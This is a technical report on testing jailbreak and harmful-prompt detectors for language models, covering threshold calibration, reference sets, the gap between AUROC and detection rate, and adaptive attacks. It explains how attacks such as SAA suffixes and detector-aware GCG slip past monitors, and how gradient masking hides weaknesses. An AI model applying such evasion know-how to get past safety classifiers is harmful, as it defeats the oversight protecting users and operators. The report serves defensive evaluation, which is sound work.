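Grey images are common in ordinary use, and reordered channels are a common programming error. Inverted colours are rare unless someone chooses them. The rates for the first two changes are fairly low, but they are raw flip rates with no noise floor subtracted. They also count only lost flags, so they don't measure any false alarms the changes caused. The comparison between companies also depends on the threshold. Alecci and colleagues counted an image as flagged by Amazon if the service returned any warning label, but required Google's service to rate a category as likely or very likely.

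*FAIR* (2026) describes a training method meant to make detectors of AI-generated images rely less on fine texture. At a JPEG quality of 95, the method improved the accuracy of a detector called PatchCraft by 18.55%, but at a quality of 50, PatchCraft did worse with the method than without it. A harm classifier probably relies more on shapes than on fine texture, so compression may reduce its accuracy less, but the reversal is a good reason to test several quality settings.

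### A worked test matrix

Suppose a team runs an English-language service with a text guard and an image filter, both set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its text clean-up applies NFC, removes invisible characters and collapses whitespace. Where the clean-up should make two inputs identical, the team allows no flips. Elsewhere it allows flips in up to 1% of harmful examples and 0.01% of harmless ones, after subtracting the noise floor. These limits are illustrative.

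| Change | Expected invariance | Allowed flips, harmful / harmless | Action if the cell fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write é as two characters | Exact | 0 / 0 | Find the stage that skips NFC |
| Run the clean-up twice | Exact | 0 / 0 | Reorder the steps |
| Put a zero-width space in a word | Exact | 0 / 0 | Correct the removal list |
| Write the prompt in capitals | Hoped for | 1% / 0.01% | Add capitalised copies to the training data |
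| Change the date in the template | Hoped for | 1% / 0.01% | Remove the date from the guard's template |
| Add a long harmless document | Hoped for | 1% / 0.01% | Use overlapping windows and reset the threshold |
| Save the image again as a JPEG | Hoped for | 1% / 0.01% | Add compressed copies to the training data |
| Use another resizing method | Hoped for | 1% / 0.01% | Keep the old method or refit the filter |
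| Swap red and blue | None | Not applicable | Check the channel order with a red test image |

The team can compare the processed strings directly for the exact rows. For the other rows, it needs about 30,000 harmless examples with no flips to support a limit of 0.01%, as calculated earlier.

Suppose changing the date alters the verdicts on 18 of 1,000 harmful prompts, while rerunning the unchanged version alters 3. The excess is 1.5%, so the cell fails. If 17 of the 18 prompts lost their flag, the scores have probably shifted down, and a lower threshold may recover most of the lost flags, provided false alarms stay within the limit. If nine prompts lost a flag and nine gained one, moving the threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other. The team should then take the date out of the template or train the guard on many different dates.

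## Choosing the reference set and the threshold

A detector whose score is unaffected by scale still depends on two sets of examples chosen by its developer. The detector compares each new input with the labelled examples in the reference set, and the developer uses the harmless examples in the calibration set to set the threshold. For example, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK) ranks stored prompts by their distance from a new one, so its score depends on which prompts the developer stored. The score has no natural cut-off, so the developer sets one by scoring harmless prompts.

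The most detailed evidence on both choices comes from *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), an independent re-evaluation of MTK and several other detectors.

### Setting a threshold with 200 prompts

Write s(x; R) for the score of prompt x with reference set R, C for the calibration set, and α for the false positive rate the developer will accept. The threshold is

τ = Q_(1−α)({s(x; R) : x in C})

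where Q_(1−α) is the quantile that a share 1 − α of the calibration scores do not exceed. With 200 calibration prompts and a target of 5%, the developer sorts the 200 scores and takes the 190th as the threshold, which leaves ten prompts above it. A strictly increasing change to every score leaves the same prompt in 190th place, so recomputing the threshold restores the old verdicts.

Another 200 prompts from the same source would have given a slightly different threshold. If no scores tie, the true FPR of a threshold at the k-th smallest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters n − k + 1 and k, whatever the distribution of the scores. For 200 prompts, this gives:

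| Target FPR | Threshold | 95% range for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190th score | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 1% | 198th score | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 200th score (the highest) | 0.01% to 1.8% |

The relative error depends mainly on how many calibration prompts score above the threshold. If the threshold is set so that 0.1% of prompts score above it, a developer needs 10,000 calibration prompts to have ten above it.

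There is also a 58% chance that the true FPR of the 190th score is above 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this problem in simulations and proposes a stricter choice of k. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out the procedure, known as the umbrella algorithm. The developer picks a tolerated risk δ that the true FPR exceeds α, then uses the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, where

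v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), for j = k to n

This is the probability that at least k of the n calibration scores fall below the true cut-off, which would make the k-th score too low a threshold. With 200 prompts, a target of 5% and a risk of 5%, the threshold is the 196th score. Only four calibration prompts score above it, so the detector will miss more attacks than it would without the guarantee.

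The calibration set is too small if even its highest score is too risky as a threshold, which happens when (1 − α)^n exceeds δ. The developer therefore needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) prompts. At a risk δ of 5%, this is 59 prompts for an FPR α of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this minimum applies only to the harmless prompts held back for calibration, not to the training data.

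The harmless examples used to set the threshold should be kept out of the outlier detector's training data. Zhang and colleagues describe the threshold for their method, MTK, in three ways: as a quantile over the same harmless examples that train the detector, as a quantile over 200 separate prompts, and as a value set on a fifth of the validation data. The first would probably cause extra false alarms, because training examples look less unusual than new prompts. The released code for language models omits the thresholding step, so Tehabsim and colleagues had to approximate it.

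### Curated prompts and real users

All these calculations assume that future harmless prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts. To test what happens when they don't, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 curated prompts from Dolly and applied them to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real messages to chatbots.

They tested five detectors on the four language models that MTK supports: MTK, HiddenDetect, GradSafe, a linear activation probe and a simple perplexity baseline. GradSafe compares the gradient a prompt produces (the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights) with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. The baseline measures perplexity in windows of the prompt and needs no access to the monitored model's internal state.

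| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% |

The team estimated that chance alone could raise the measured rate to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 9%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%.

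The gap arose because Dolly prompts received lower scores than real messages, which put the threshold too low. MTK and the probe also use other Dolly prompts as harmless reference examples, so these two detectors probably give new Dolly prompts unusually low scores. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap, because setting MTK's threshold on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms. Jailbreaks hidden in the real traffic don't seem to explain it either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

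Using ranks did not visibly protect MTK here. On most models, its false positive rate rose at least as much as the linear probe's, even though the probe uses magnitudes. This is expected because the invariance proof covers changes in the scale of the values but not changes in what users write.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, and showed how much of the earlier detection had depended on excess false alarms. On Llama 2, the linear probe's detection rate, averaged across attack types, was 95.4% with the Dolly threshold and 70.5% with the ToxicChat threshold. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

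*SALLIE* (2026), on a detector for jailbreaks and injected instructions in text and images, reports a larger gap. The detector's developers required an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data, but one version flagged 6% of harmless text in the test, 60 times the limit. Most of that version's false alarms came from Dolly and the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. Dolly was the easy set for another group of detectors, so a developer can't assume that a standard set of harmless prompts will be easy or hard for a given detector.

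### A high AUROC with almost no detection

After recalibration, MTK's AUROC on Llama 3 was 0.918 for SAA, an attack that combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. MTK's TPR was 0.002, so it detected one attack in 500.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose 80 of 1,000 harmless prompts score higher than every attack and the other 920 score lower than every attack. Each attack then outranks 92% of the harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a 5% FPR allows only 50 false alarms, so the threshold has to lie among the scores of those 80 prompts, above every attack. The detector therefore catches no attacks at a 5% FPR, although it would catch all of them at 9%.

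More generally, if a detector catches a share t of attacks at an FPR of α, each attack it misses has at least a share α of the harmless prompts at or above it. Ignoring ties, this gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − α(1 − t)

An AUROC as high as 0.95 is therefore compatible with catching nothing at an FPR of 5%. At 0.1%, even 0.999 is.

The results on Llama 2 look much like the example. MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at an actual FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Both FPRs lie within the 2.8% to 9.0% range for a threshold based on 200 prompts, so a team that calibrated on that many could catch few of the SAA prompts or all of them, depending on which calibration prompts it drew.

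| Model | Attack | AUROC | TPR at a target FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 | Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 | PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |

The last two rows have nearly the same AUROC. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, produces varied prompts whose scores probably spread out more. The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the suffix, which may be part of the reason their scores cluster. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this by putting 850 different requests into the same template. MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama 3, compared with 96.9% without the suffix.

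The SAA suffix seems to work by making a prompt look more harmless than ordinary harmless prompts. On every model except Mistral, fewer harmful reference examples ranked ahead of the nearest harmless ones for SAA prompts than for ordinary harmless prompts. MTK detects unusual patterns of ranks, and this pattern is only mildly unusual.

The other detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% on at least one kind of attack. The linear probe also had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA on Llama 3, so no threshold would have made it useful against that attack.

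Fine-tuned guard models can show the same pattern. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.939 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%. On the same data, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 93.2%, while WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 99.6%.

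ShieldGemma's result depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used. When they were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, it caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. When they came from XSTest, which contains safe questions that resemble harmful ones, it caught 15% to 31%. The full test had 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest, so a false positive rate of 1% allowed about seven false alarms. A few difficult questions therefore set the threshold, and a service that rarely receives such questions might get much better results.

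### Replacing the reference examples

The reference set affects the scores themselves. MTK's code uses one random seed per model to set the reference examples, the sampled attacks and the outlier detector. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 50 seeds. Average AUROC changed little, but on Mistral the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The TPR covered the same range when they redrew only the reference examples.

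With the seed in the published code, Mistral's TPR for SAA was 100%. The published seeds ranked first out of 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama 2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers picked the seeds, but a user who draws a new reference set should probably expect somewhat worse results. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the variation between reference sets was not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling the test prompts.

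Random redraws can't show which examples matter, so the team also tested specific replacements. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference examples with either SAA prompts that did not appear in the test or, as a control, ordinary harmful requests from the same dataset as the removed examples. They refitted the outlier detector and recalibrated the threshold each time. The figures are TPRs at a target FPR of 5%, averaged over three reference sets.

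| Model | SAA: original | SAA: control | SAA: with SAA examples | Other attacks: original | Other attacks: control | Other attacks: with SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

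The jump on Llama 3 and Vicuna follows from MTK's feature, the average position of the ten nearest harmless examples. If all 200 new SAA examples are closer than those ten, the feature rises from its minimum of 5.5 to 205.5, which is easy to flag as unusual.

However, detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell. On Llama 3 and Vicuna it fell by 6 to 7 points while the control hardly changed, so the SAA examples were responsible. On Llama 2 the control fell about as much, so the loss there may come from removing the old examples. On Mistral, detection of both SAA and the other attacks fell. The control accounts for most of the small decline in SAA detection, but not for the drop from 41.7% to 9.5% on the other attacks. A fix that works on one model can therefore make the detector much worse on another.

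Adding known jailbreaks also gives up one of MTK's advantages, which is that it doesn't need them. A developer who adds them is in effect training a classifier on known attacks, and has to keep adding examples as new attacks appear.

A few flawed examples can also distort a detector's results. Three harmful reference examples in the Llama 2 set were formatting artefacts from their source dataset, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across the 50 seeds, the more of these artefacts a reference set contained, the higher MTK's AUROC for SAA (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing the artefacts with ordinary harmful requests lowered that AUROC, while replacing ordinary examples had a much smaller effect. These three entries out of 1,600 made the detector look better at ranking this attack than its other examples would justify, although they contributed little to the low TPR at 5%.

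Llorente-Saguer found a simpler artefact. Harmful prompts in AdvBench all end in a full stop, while Alpaca's harmless prompts almost never end in punctuation. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Scale invariance does not prevent this problem, because a detector can learn this difference from ranks as easily as from magnitudes.

### MTK against a linear probe

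Tehabsim and colleagues trained the linear probe on the same 1,600 reference examples that MTK uses, so comparing the two is a useful check on whether ranks bring any advantage. The table shows the average TPR over the twelve kinds of attack, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Model | MTK, 1% FPR | Probe, 1% FPR | MTK, 5% FPR | Probe, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% | 70.5% |
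| Llama 3 | 17.4% | 41.6% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.0% | 28.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 36.9% | 18.8% | 55.4% | 40.3% |

MTK did better than the probe on three of the four models at a target FPR of 5%, but only on Vicuna at 1%. The Vicuna result is doubtful because MTK's actual FPR there was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the probe. The test also used MTK's published seeds, which were among its best.

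The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks, because MTK reads every layer and trains its outlier detector only on harmless examples, while the probe reads one layer and learns from both classes. With 500 harmless test prompts, an FPR of 1% is also only five false alarms. But on this evidence, a developer who needs a strict threshold has no reason to prefer MTK to a much simpler classifier that uses magnitudes.

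Neither the probe nor windowed perplexity is good enough to rely on alone. The probe's average detection rate of 41.6% on Llama 3 was the highest any internal detector reached at a 1% FPR. Windowed perplexity averaged only 8.5% to 17.1%, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because random suffixes are hard for a language model to predict. It could be useful alongside an internal detector, as long as their combined FPR stays within the limit.

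### Choosing the data in practice

Calibration prompts should come from the service's own traffic, excluding any that are also in the reference set. Logged traffic also contains attacks, which can distort a strict threshold. Suppose a team calibrates on 10,000 logged prompts for an FPR of 0.1%, which leaves ten prompts above the threshold. If the 50 highest-scoring prompts are unnoticed jailbreaks, those ten are all jailbreaks and the detector misses the other 40. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring calibration prompts and remove the clear attacks.

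Once the detector is running, the share of traffic it flags is an easy check on the threshold. Attacks are usually rare, so if a detector calibrated to flag 0.1% of prompts flags 0.5%, most of the extra flags are probably false alarms. A low flag rate is less informative because it can also mean that the detector has stopped catching anything.

The developer should recompute both the reference activations and the threshold after every model update. A new threshold isn't always enough. When Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe on the base version of a small Gemma 3 model and applied it to the instruction-tuned version, the AUROC was still 0.922, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 17.5%. A probe refitted on the tuned version had a TPR of 75.1% at the same FPR.

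A team could draw 20 versions of the reference set from the same sources, recalibrate the threshold for each, and report the median and worst results. If it then deploys the best version, it should test that version on attacks not used to select it, because selecting the best of 20 inflates its score. Averaging scores from several reference sets might reduce dependence on any one set, but this needs testing.

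Researchers should report results separately for each kind of attack, with the number of prompts and of distinct harmful requests. On Vicuna, MTK caught 10 of 19 prompts from one version of a persuasion-based attack (95% interval 29% to 76%). The SAA test had 500 prompts but only one harmful request. Averages over all attacks are a poor basis for a decision because an attacker can try several and keep the one that works. Tehabsim and colleagues excluded attackers who optimise against the detector, but even someone who only copies published jailbreaks can do this.

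## Testing against a deliberate adversary

A low flip rate under incidental changes is weak evidence of security, because an adversary can try many changes and keep the one that works. In the tokenisation tests, a model that lost almost no accuracy under random segmentation lost about a quarter of its accuracy when Steger and colleagues searched for the most damaging segmentation.

Better evidence comes from an adaptive evaluation, a test in which the adversary knows the defence and optimises against it.

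### Random noise and worst-case noise

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) quantifies the gap between adversarial changes and random noise for a linear classifier, which computes f(x) = w·x + b and flags an input if the result is positive. The shortest change that alters the classification is parallel to w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of the length of noise in a random direction lies along w, so the noise has to be roughly √d times as long to have the same effect.

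For a more exact comparison, they take the greatest length at which random changes flip the verdict at most 1% of the time. By their theorem, this is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the length of the shortest adversarial change. For large d, a normal approximation gives a ratio of √d/2.33. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations, random noise must be about 28 times as long as the shortest adversarial change to flip 1% of verdicts. At ten times the length of the shortest adversarial change, fewer than one in a billion random changes would flip the verdict.

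The team measured both lengths for classifiers that tell handwritten fours from fives, using images scaled to length 1.

| Classifier | Test error | Shortest adversarial change | Random change that flips 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Second-degree polynomial | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Third-degree polynomial | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |

The linear classifier withstood random noise almost as long as the image vector, but an adversary needed a change only one-twelfth the length of that noise. This fits the theory well, since the images have 784 pixels and √784/2.33 is about 12. The gaps were nearly as large for the two polynomial classifiers, even though they are not linear. The search for adversarial changes can miss shorter ones, so the true gaps may be larger.

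The theory concerns changes to the numbers the classifier reads. Someone writing a prompt cannot set a model's activations one by one, so the factor of √d does not carry over directly to text.

### The radius of a pairwise vote

A vote among pairs of features isn't linear, but its worst case is easy to calculate. As with rounding errors, the larger value in a pair can fall while the smaller one rises, so a pair whose values differ by g can flip only if at least one value moves by g/2 or more.

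For example, five pairs with no features in common might vote 4 to 1 for harm, with gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 in the four pairs that support the verdict. To reverse the majority, the adversary has to flip two of those four. The easiest two have gaps of 0.2 and 0.5, and flipping them requires moving each feature in the first pair by 0.1 and each feature in the second by 0.25. The verdict therefore holds as long as every feature moves by less than 0.25, which is the radius of the vote.

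In general, if m of k pairs support the verdict and k is odd, the adversary must flip r = m − (k − 1)/2 of them. Sorting the gaps of the supporting pairs from smallest to largest gives

radius = g_(r) / 2

where g_(r) is the r-th smallest gap. Voting helps here, since a classifier that relied only on the closest pair would have a radius of 0.1. The formula remains safe when pairs share features, but it may then be too cautious, because a move that flips one pair can strengthen another.

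Random changes are again far less damaging than deliberate ones. An adversary who can move every feature by up to 0.3 in either direction succeeds every time. If every feature instead moves by a random amount within that limit, with all amounts equally likely, the pair with the smallest gap flips 22% of the time and the next one 1.4%, so both flip in only about 0.3% of cases. The other two supporting pairs can't flip at all.

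The radius also depends on how the budget is defined. If the adversary can change only a few features but can move each one any distance, changing two features, one in each of two supporting pairs, is enough to overturn this vote, however large the gaps are. Top-scoring-pair classifiers use each feature in only one pair, so changing one feature can change at most one vote.

#### When ignoring scale helps

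Invariance can make an adversary's job harder by stopping the classifier from relying on a fragile cue. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with tiny images of either a vertical or a horizontal line, where every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical images and slightly darker in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate them perfectly, but only by using this difference in brightness. For two-by-two-pixel images with a brightness shift of 0.05, a change of length 0.1 is enough to fool it.

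They also examine a quadratic classifier, which is just as accurate but needs a change of length 0.71. Its formula is

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

The factorised form on the right, which the paper does not give, shows that the classification depends on only two comparisons, one along each diagonal of the image. Brightening or darkening the whole image cannot affect them, so an adversary has to alter the line itself. The benefit depends on orientation being a more robust cue than brightness. A comparison between two nearly equal features would be just as fragile as the linear classifier.

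#### Feature budgets and text edits

A radius means little without a scale. Doubling every feature doubles the radius in the five-pair example to 0.5, but the classifier is no harder to fool. A tester can instead let the adversary move each feature by up to c of its own standard deviations, measured over harmless prompts. A pair with standard deviations σ_i and σ_j can then flip only if

c ≥ g / (σ_i + σ_j)

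With a gap of 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, c is 1. A move of one standard deviation is well within the ordinary variation between prompts, so this margin would not be comfortable.

If the classifier compares pixels, the adversary controls the features directly. Researchers testing image classifiers often let the adversary change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Under that limit, the adversary cannot reverse a comparison between two pixels that differ by more than 16 levels.

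Text has no such direct link. Changing one word can move thousands of activations by large amounts, and many small movements of the activations correspond to no text at all. A radius of 0.25 therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict will survive a one-word edit. It also doesn't mean that some edit can move the features in the way needed to change the verdict.

To connect the two, a developer would need an upper limit, L, on how far a single permitted edit to any text can move any feature. The verdict would then stay the same after n edits if nL were below 0.25. The largest movement in a sample of edits is only a lower limit on L, since an adversary may find an edit that moves a feature further.

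### How hard comparisons can hide a weakness

Attacks on neural networks often follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. A hard comparison provides no such direction. In the five-pair example, moving every feature by 0.05 in any direction leaves the vote at 4 to 1, so the attack algorithm has no gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The radius is still 0.25, but a tester who sees the attack fail may conclude that the classifier is much more robust than it is.

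*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early defence built on ranks. The defence has each of the last five layers of an image classifier rank all 1,000 classes twice, once using the layer's positive responses and once using its negative ones. It then combines the ten rankings with a Borda count, which gives a class one point for every class ranked below it, and predicts the class with the most points. The hope is that an adversary who fools the network's final output will not have fooled all the layers equally.

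On a standard set of 50,000 images, the method correctly classified 22% of attacked images, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 66%. The team also tried three attacks that don't use gradients and took the good results as a sign that the method was not masking gradients.

But these tests seem to have used images made to fool the network's ordinary output, not the vote. In most of them, the team counted only images that the ordinary network misclassified after the attack, so its accuracy was exactly zero. The results therefore measure how well attacks on one classifier carry over to another. They don't show how well the vote withstands an adversary who targets it directly, with or without gradients.

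A Borda count limits the influence of each ranking. With 1,000 classes, one ranking can change the difference between two classes' totals by at most 1,998 points. This limit helps if an adversary can corrupt only one or two voters, but a change to the image affects all ten.

Earlier defences give reason for caution. Tiwari and colleagues note that four methods with reported accuracies of 75% to 86% under attack fell to 0% when other researchers tested them more thoroughly. REGroup doesn't seem to have been independently re-evaluated, but a later defence with a similar design has.

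#### A re-evaluation of a sorting ensemble

The later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several layers. It adjusts the layers' scores, sorts them for each class and uses the third-highest. This keeps some information about the scores' magnitude, unlike a Borda count, but the sorting still disrupts gradients. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, using 100 images from each of two standard datasets and changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

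| Test | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attack suite from the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks found on a version that averages instead of sorting | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The third row is the most relevant to comparison rules. The team replaced the sorting step with a plain average, built attacks on that smoother version, and tested them on the real defence. These attacks worked better than those built with the sorting step, so the step had hidden much of the weakness. A longer attack on the full defence, including sorting, had already lowered accuracy to 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% on CIFAR-100. The switch to averaging therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the second and third rows on CIFAR-10, and about half on CIFAR-100. The defence also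 adds random noise, and much of the remaining decline came from averaging over that noise and running the attack for longer.

A simple check would have raised doubts about the original evaluation. Researchers can refit a classifier's last layer so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial version nearby, then run the attack on the refitted classifier. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

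The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes larger than the stated limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, discovered it. In the corrected version, the team saved the altered images and checked their attack with a separate program.

#### What an adaptive evaluation should include

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone testing a comparison-based safety classifier:

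1. State what the adversary knows, what they can change and by how much, and how many attempts they have.
2. Test the whole system, including text clean-up, the reference set and the threshold used in deployment.
3. Look for attacks on a smooth approximation of the classifier, but count them only if they succeed on the real one.
4. Add a search that doesn't use gradients and targets the real classifier's score or verdict.
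5. Confirm that the attack is strong enough. With no limit on the size of the change, it should always succeed.
6. Use a separate program to check that each successful input obeys the limit and evades the classifier, and have someone confirm that it still causes harm.

The fifth step is easy to carry out. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of ballot classifiers, one attack on a small image network could change every pixel to any value, yet the network still classified 16% of the images correctly. A working attack with that much freedom should have reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers took the result as evidence of gradient masking and changed the attack.

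### Adaptive tests of jailbreak detectors

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that re-evaluated the image defence) ran the most extensive adaptive test of a rank-based safety classifier, on their own detector, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK). They assumed an adversary with full access to the model's weights, its gradients and the detector. They extended GCG, an attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, to optimise for evading the detector as well as making the model comply. They tailored the attack to each detector they tested and set each detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

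The test compared MTK with four detectors that don't use ranks. HiddenDetect and GradSafe appeared earlier in this report. SaP checks whether a prompt's activations lie inside a region learned from safe examples, and HSF applies a small neural network to the last layer. The last two columns give the share of all attacks that both got the model to comply and escaped detection.

| Detector | Caught, ordinary GCG, Llama 2 | Caught, adaptive, Llama 2 | Caught, adaptive, Vicuna | Complied and escaped, Llama 2 | Complied and escaped, Vicuna |
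|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |

This is a large advantage for MTK, but MTK may be harder to optimise against without being harder to evade. The other detectors use smooth functions of the activations, so the attack could target their scores directly. MTK's ranks have no useful gradient, so the team had to use distances between activations instead.

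They tried three substitutes on Llama 2. The first made the prompt's activations more like those of all the harmless reference prompts, the second made them more like those of the nearest harmless prompt, and the third moved them towards those of the harmless prompts and away from those of the harmful ones. They tested each substitute at nine settings, with increasing weight on evasion.

If a substitute worked well, putting more weight on evasion should have made the attack harder to detect. With the third substitute, which the team considers the strongest, MTK caught 76% of attacks at both the lowest and highest weights, and from 71% to 95% at the weights in between, with no clear trend. With the second, detection rose from 75% to 100% as the weight increased. Detection eventually fell only with the first, to 29%, but at that weight just 21% of the prompts got the model to comply.

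If giving evasion more weight doesn't make an attack harder to detect, the attack is probably optimising the wrong quantity. MTK uses the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts, but the first and third substitutes use the total distance to hundreds of reference prompts, which can shrink without bringing the nearest ten any closer. Zhang and colleagues attribute MTK's robustness to the geometry of the activations, but gradient masking could explain much of it. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts at every layer.

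The paper's headline detection rate of 85% is both the result on Vicuna and the average over all 27 combinations of substitute and weight on Llama 2. The Llama 2 average includes six combinations whose prompts never got the model to comply, and MTK caught all of those prompts. Excluding these combinations lowers the average to 81%.

A real adversary would look for the most effective setting, which both succeeded and escaped detection on 19% of attacks. If the adversary could try all 27 settings on the same request, that rate would be at least 19%, and about 90% if the settings succeeded independently. Because the settings are variants of one attack, their successes are almost certainly not independent, but the paper reports no combined figure.

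The measurements may also be imprecise. The team describes a test set of 500 attacks, but 17 of the 18 detection rates for the first and third substitutes match a whole number of prompts out of 21, after rounding. That would be a strange coincidence if each rate came from 500 prompts. If each came from about 21, a detection rate of 76% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 92%.

The adaptive attacks start from GCG, which MTK detects well, but an adversary has no reason to start there. SAA, which nobody designed to evade MTK, can do better than these adaptive attacks. In the re-evaluation by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA jailbreaks on Llama 3 after recalibration.

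#### Refusal trajectories and production probes

Designers can also try to make a detector robust by basing it on a signal that attacks fail to remove. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, which changes activations inside a model to find which ones affect its behaviour. They found a sparse pattern of activity that precedes a refusal and is spread over several layers and tokens. This pattern often persisted even when GCG suppressed the signs of refusal at the end of the prompt.

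Their detector, SALO, looks for this pattern in the raw activations from a chosen range of layers, so it depends on magnitudes, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that it is scale-invariant. With a threshold set on XSTest, it improved detection of several kinds of jailbreak on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. They also tested adaptive GCG attacks and encoded prompts, and say the results clarify both the promise and the limitations of the approach. If the pattern does survive attacks that target it, the reason would be where in the model SALO looks, since it does not use ranks.

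Google's results with production probes are less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyber misuse on existing jailbreaks and on attacks from automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past the classifier. They used neither kind of attack to train the probes or set the threshold. Their new designs handled long prompts much better, but they write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

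Google deployed probes in Gemini anyway. This seems reasonable, since a probe takes little compute to run and many people who misuse a model probably don't optimise against its filters. The team presents the probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures that act on user accounts.

### Designs that limit the adversary

A designer can identify the changes an adversary is able to make and build a classifier whose score those changes can't lower. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) do this for Windows malware in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Someone who has a malicious program but not its source code can easily add useless sections or system calls, but can't easily remove the parts that make it work. The team therefore uses features that additions can only increase, such as the number of sections, and a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises.

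Every permitted change leaves each feature equal or larger, so the score can't fall, and a program above the threshold stays above it after any number of changes. This guarantee has no radius because it holds for changes of any size. It also differs from the invariance of comparison rules, whose output stays the same when an increasing function is applied to their features, because a monotone detector's score can rise when its features increase.

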